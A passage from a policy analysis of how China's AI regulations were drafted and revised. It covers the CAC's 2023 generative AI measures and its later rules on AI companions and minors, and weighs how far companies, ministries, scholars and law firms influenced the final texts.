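The retraining clause looks like a compromise, since the final rules kept the duty to correct the model but dropped the deadline. Retraining a large model is expensive and may not remove the fault, so developers had good reason to oppose a fixed deadline. The fines were less of a concern, since even the maximum of 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) was trivial for a company such as Baidu. The final rules also kept the power to suspend a service, which was a much greater threat than the fines.

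The removal of the ban on profiling is the clearest sign that commercial interests may have played a part. Providers can't guarantee that a model's output is true, but they can avoid building profiles of users from their questions. Removing the ban therefore helped companies at the expense of users, although China's general law on personal information still applied. Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) notes that the CAC also dropped a clause on checking users' real identities. That change may have mattered less, because the draft had based the duty on the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force.

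The timing leaves some doubt about how much the formal consultation achieved. The CAC approved the final version on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. Han Kun (2023) published its analysis and suggestions on 12 May, two days after the deadline. Thirteen days was enough to soften widely criticised clauses, but not to weigh dozens of competing proposals. Officials may have heard the main objections privately and been ready to make concessions before the consultation ended.

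Other ministries may also have wanted a softer text. The six new signatories included the NDRC, MOST and MIIT, all of which promote the industry. The final version has new passages that give development the same weight as security, encourage innovation and support the sharing of computing power and public data. Similarly, the earlier regulation gained an anti-monopoly clause when the market regulator signed it.

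The political climate was also changing. On 12 July Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that the premier had publicly backed large internet companies. This came too late to cause the changes the CAC had approved in May, but it suggests that the leadership wanted a more supportive policy regardless of what the companies had said about the draft.

Some revisions made the rules stricter for companies. Sun and Zeng interpret the final Article 19 as requiring providers to hand over training data and algorithms during an inspection, whereas the draft required only descriptions of them. The CAC also gained the power to have foreign services blocked, and the requirement to uphold "Core Socialist Values" stayed. Developers had won more realistic rules, but regulators still had close control over launches through the filing process.

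### The human-like interaction rules

The CAC published a draft of its rules on AI companions and similar services in December 2025, four months before the final version. The user thresholds for a safety assessment did not change, but the rules on minors became stricter. The draft would have let companies offer emotional companionship to minors with a guardian's consent, whereas the final rules ban AI partners for minors.

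Company lobbying is unlikely to explain that ban, which closed part of the companies' market. The CAC's own aims explain more, since the companion rules extend its long-standing concern about addiction to a new product. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, trace the CAC's addiction policy to controls on online games that began in 2005. They also note that the April 2023 draft on generative AI required providers to protect all users from addiction, while the final version protected only minors.

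Outsiders had to bring the subject of delivery riders to officials' attention, but officials were already worried about addiction among minors. Parents and scholars may still have affected the details. Chen and Xu report that many parents welcomed strict limits on online games, and similar pressure could have helped turn a consent requirement into a ban. Crediting a particular scholar or group would require an earlier proposal that matched the final clause and some evidence that the drafters had seen it.

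### Who has power over the rules?

Chen and Xu argue that the state, companies and society produce China's AI rules together, and that not everything the state does in this field serves its own survival. In 2022, for example, companies such as Tencent and Kuaishou worked with universities on guidelines for building AI-based applications for minors. In 2021, ByteDance limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin, its short-video app. Chen and Xu attribute such measures mainly to public concern about children.

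Chen and Xu also describe companies that go further than the law. In February 2024 a video blogger with millions of followers pretended to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in Paris. The police gave her an administrative penalty for spreading rumours, but the major platforms punished her much more heavily by permanently closing her accounts, which had earned an estimated 20 million yuan or more a year. Chen and Xu attribute the platforms' severity to the public's dislike of falsehood and advertisers' fear of being associated with it.

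This account fits the delivery riders and child protection well, because many people wanted action and the state had little reason to refuse. But it may overstate how freely companies acted. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of ByteDance's Toutiao app for three weeks, and another regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. After that, ByteDance had a strong incentive to restrict its services before officials did.

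Chen and Xu's cases show that many organisations help to run the system, but in none of them does a company or association win a change that officials opposed. The cases do not cover frontier risks, and Chen and Xu say that politically sensitive areas deserve separate study.

*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines the state's roles as investor in, regulator of and customer of AI companies. Cheng and Lim find a more collaborative relationship than many scholars describe, though they agree there is some truth in the view that these roles are ways to steer companies that depend on the state. The state usually holds minority stakes and leaves daily management to private executives, although it can influence strategy through board seats and special shares. Its contracts can be strict. One required Yitu, a facial recognition company, to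 hand over the source code it had written for a railway police bureau and delete the bureau's data.

Company leaders can also formally propose policy. In 2022 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to call for rules that would help self-driving cars reach the market. Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature. These proposals have known dates and went through official channels, so they pass two of the tests. But Cheng and Lim do not match them to clauses in later rules, and a proposal for a technology the government already supports would be weak evidence of influence anyway.

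There is stronger evidence that companies can shape policy through what they do. JD.com, an online retailer, began testing delivery drones across Shaanxi province in 2017 with the provincial government's permission. The following year, the national aviation regulator made it the lead company in an official pilot scheme there. JD.com had shown regulators a working service, which may have been more persuasive than a policy paper. Open-weight models may be a similar case. Several leading developers were already routinely releasing their models for free by the time MOFCOM proposed export licences, and the ministry offered almost automatic approval for such releases.

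The state invests in AI companies and buys their products, so it has its own reasons not to impose duties they cannot meet. This could explain the softer measures of 2023 without any lobbying. It does not explain the new clause on delivery riders, which put pressure on powerful platforms. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority.

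In September 2025, Geopolitechs questioned how much influence academic debate has. The record of the expert draft laws is consistent with that doubt, since their main ideas on open-weight models remain proposals. Geopolitechs also described the CAC as being in no hurry to issue new binding rules, but this soon looked dated because the draft on human-like interaction came out three months later.

Scholars can also influence rules in ways that public debates do not reveal. An academic who drafts two paragraphs for a CAC bureau may affect a rule more than one who publishes an entire bill. The research on delivery riders reached regulators only after a magazine turned it into a story that millions of people read. Geopolitechs may therefore be right about academic debate, but its judgement may not hold for academic work as a whole.

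None of these accounts has been properly tested on frontier risks, because hardly any binding clauses exist to trace to outside advice. Experts' warnings have reached frameworks and standards, but officials and companies give up little by accepting a warning that carries no penalty. The rules on content, workers and children are better evidence of influence because companies had to change their products.

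### Advisers with an interest in the outcome

Companies know which requirements are impossible and which would only cost them money, but an official who relies on them for technical knowledge may struggle to tell the two apart. In 2023 the CAC dropped both a guarantee of accuracy that nobody could give and a ban on profiling that companies could have obeyed. The same could happen with open weights. A developer can truthfully say that it cannot recall a published model, then use this to argue against a duty to test the model before release, which it could carry out. Officials need technical advisers who don't depend on the developers, and an institute such as CAICT, which runs the industry's alliance, only partly meets that need.

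Consultation can also make a settled decision look more open than it was. Ministries have usually commented on a CAC draft before the public sees it, and MOFCOM made export registration compulsory on the same day it asked for views on the list of technologies. The 2023 consultation was more than a formality, since the final version differed from the draft on so many points, but it is impossible to tell how many of those changes officials had already decided to make. A public record of the comments and the CAC's response to each would help clarify this. TC260's drafters already have to keep a table of comments and responses for national standards.

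Many accounts of influence come from people who benefit from being thought influential. Scholars gain status from advising a ministry, and some publicise their role. Law firms gain clients if their comments appear to change rules. Han Kun's lawyers attributed the 2023 revisions to public feedback after their own firm had published suggestions on the draft. Concordia AI has a similar interest when it reports on its own field.

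The advisers who spoke to Sheehan about delivery riders are more credible on this point because they credited a magazine article, not themselves. Companies may instead have an incentive to keep quiet about their successes. Tencent, for example, would have had little to gain from boasting that it had named a regulation covering its own products.
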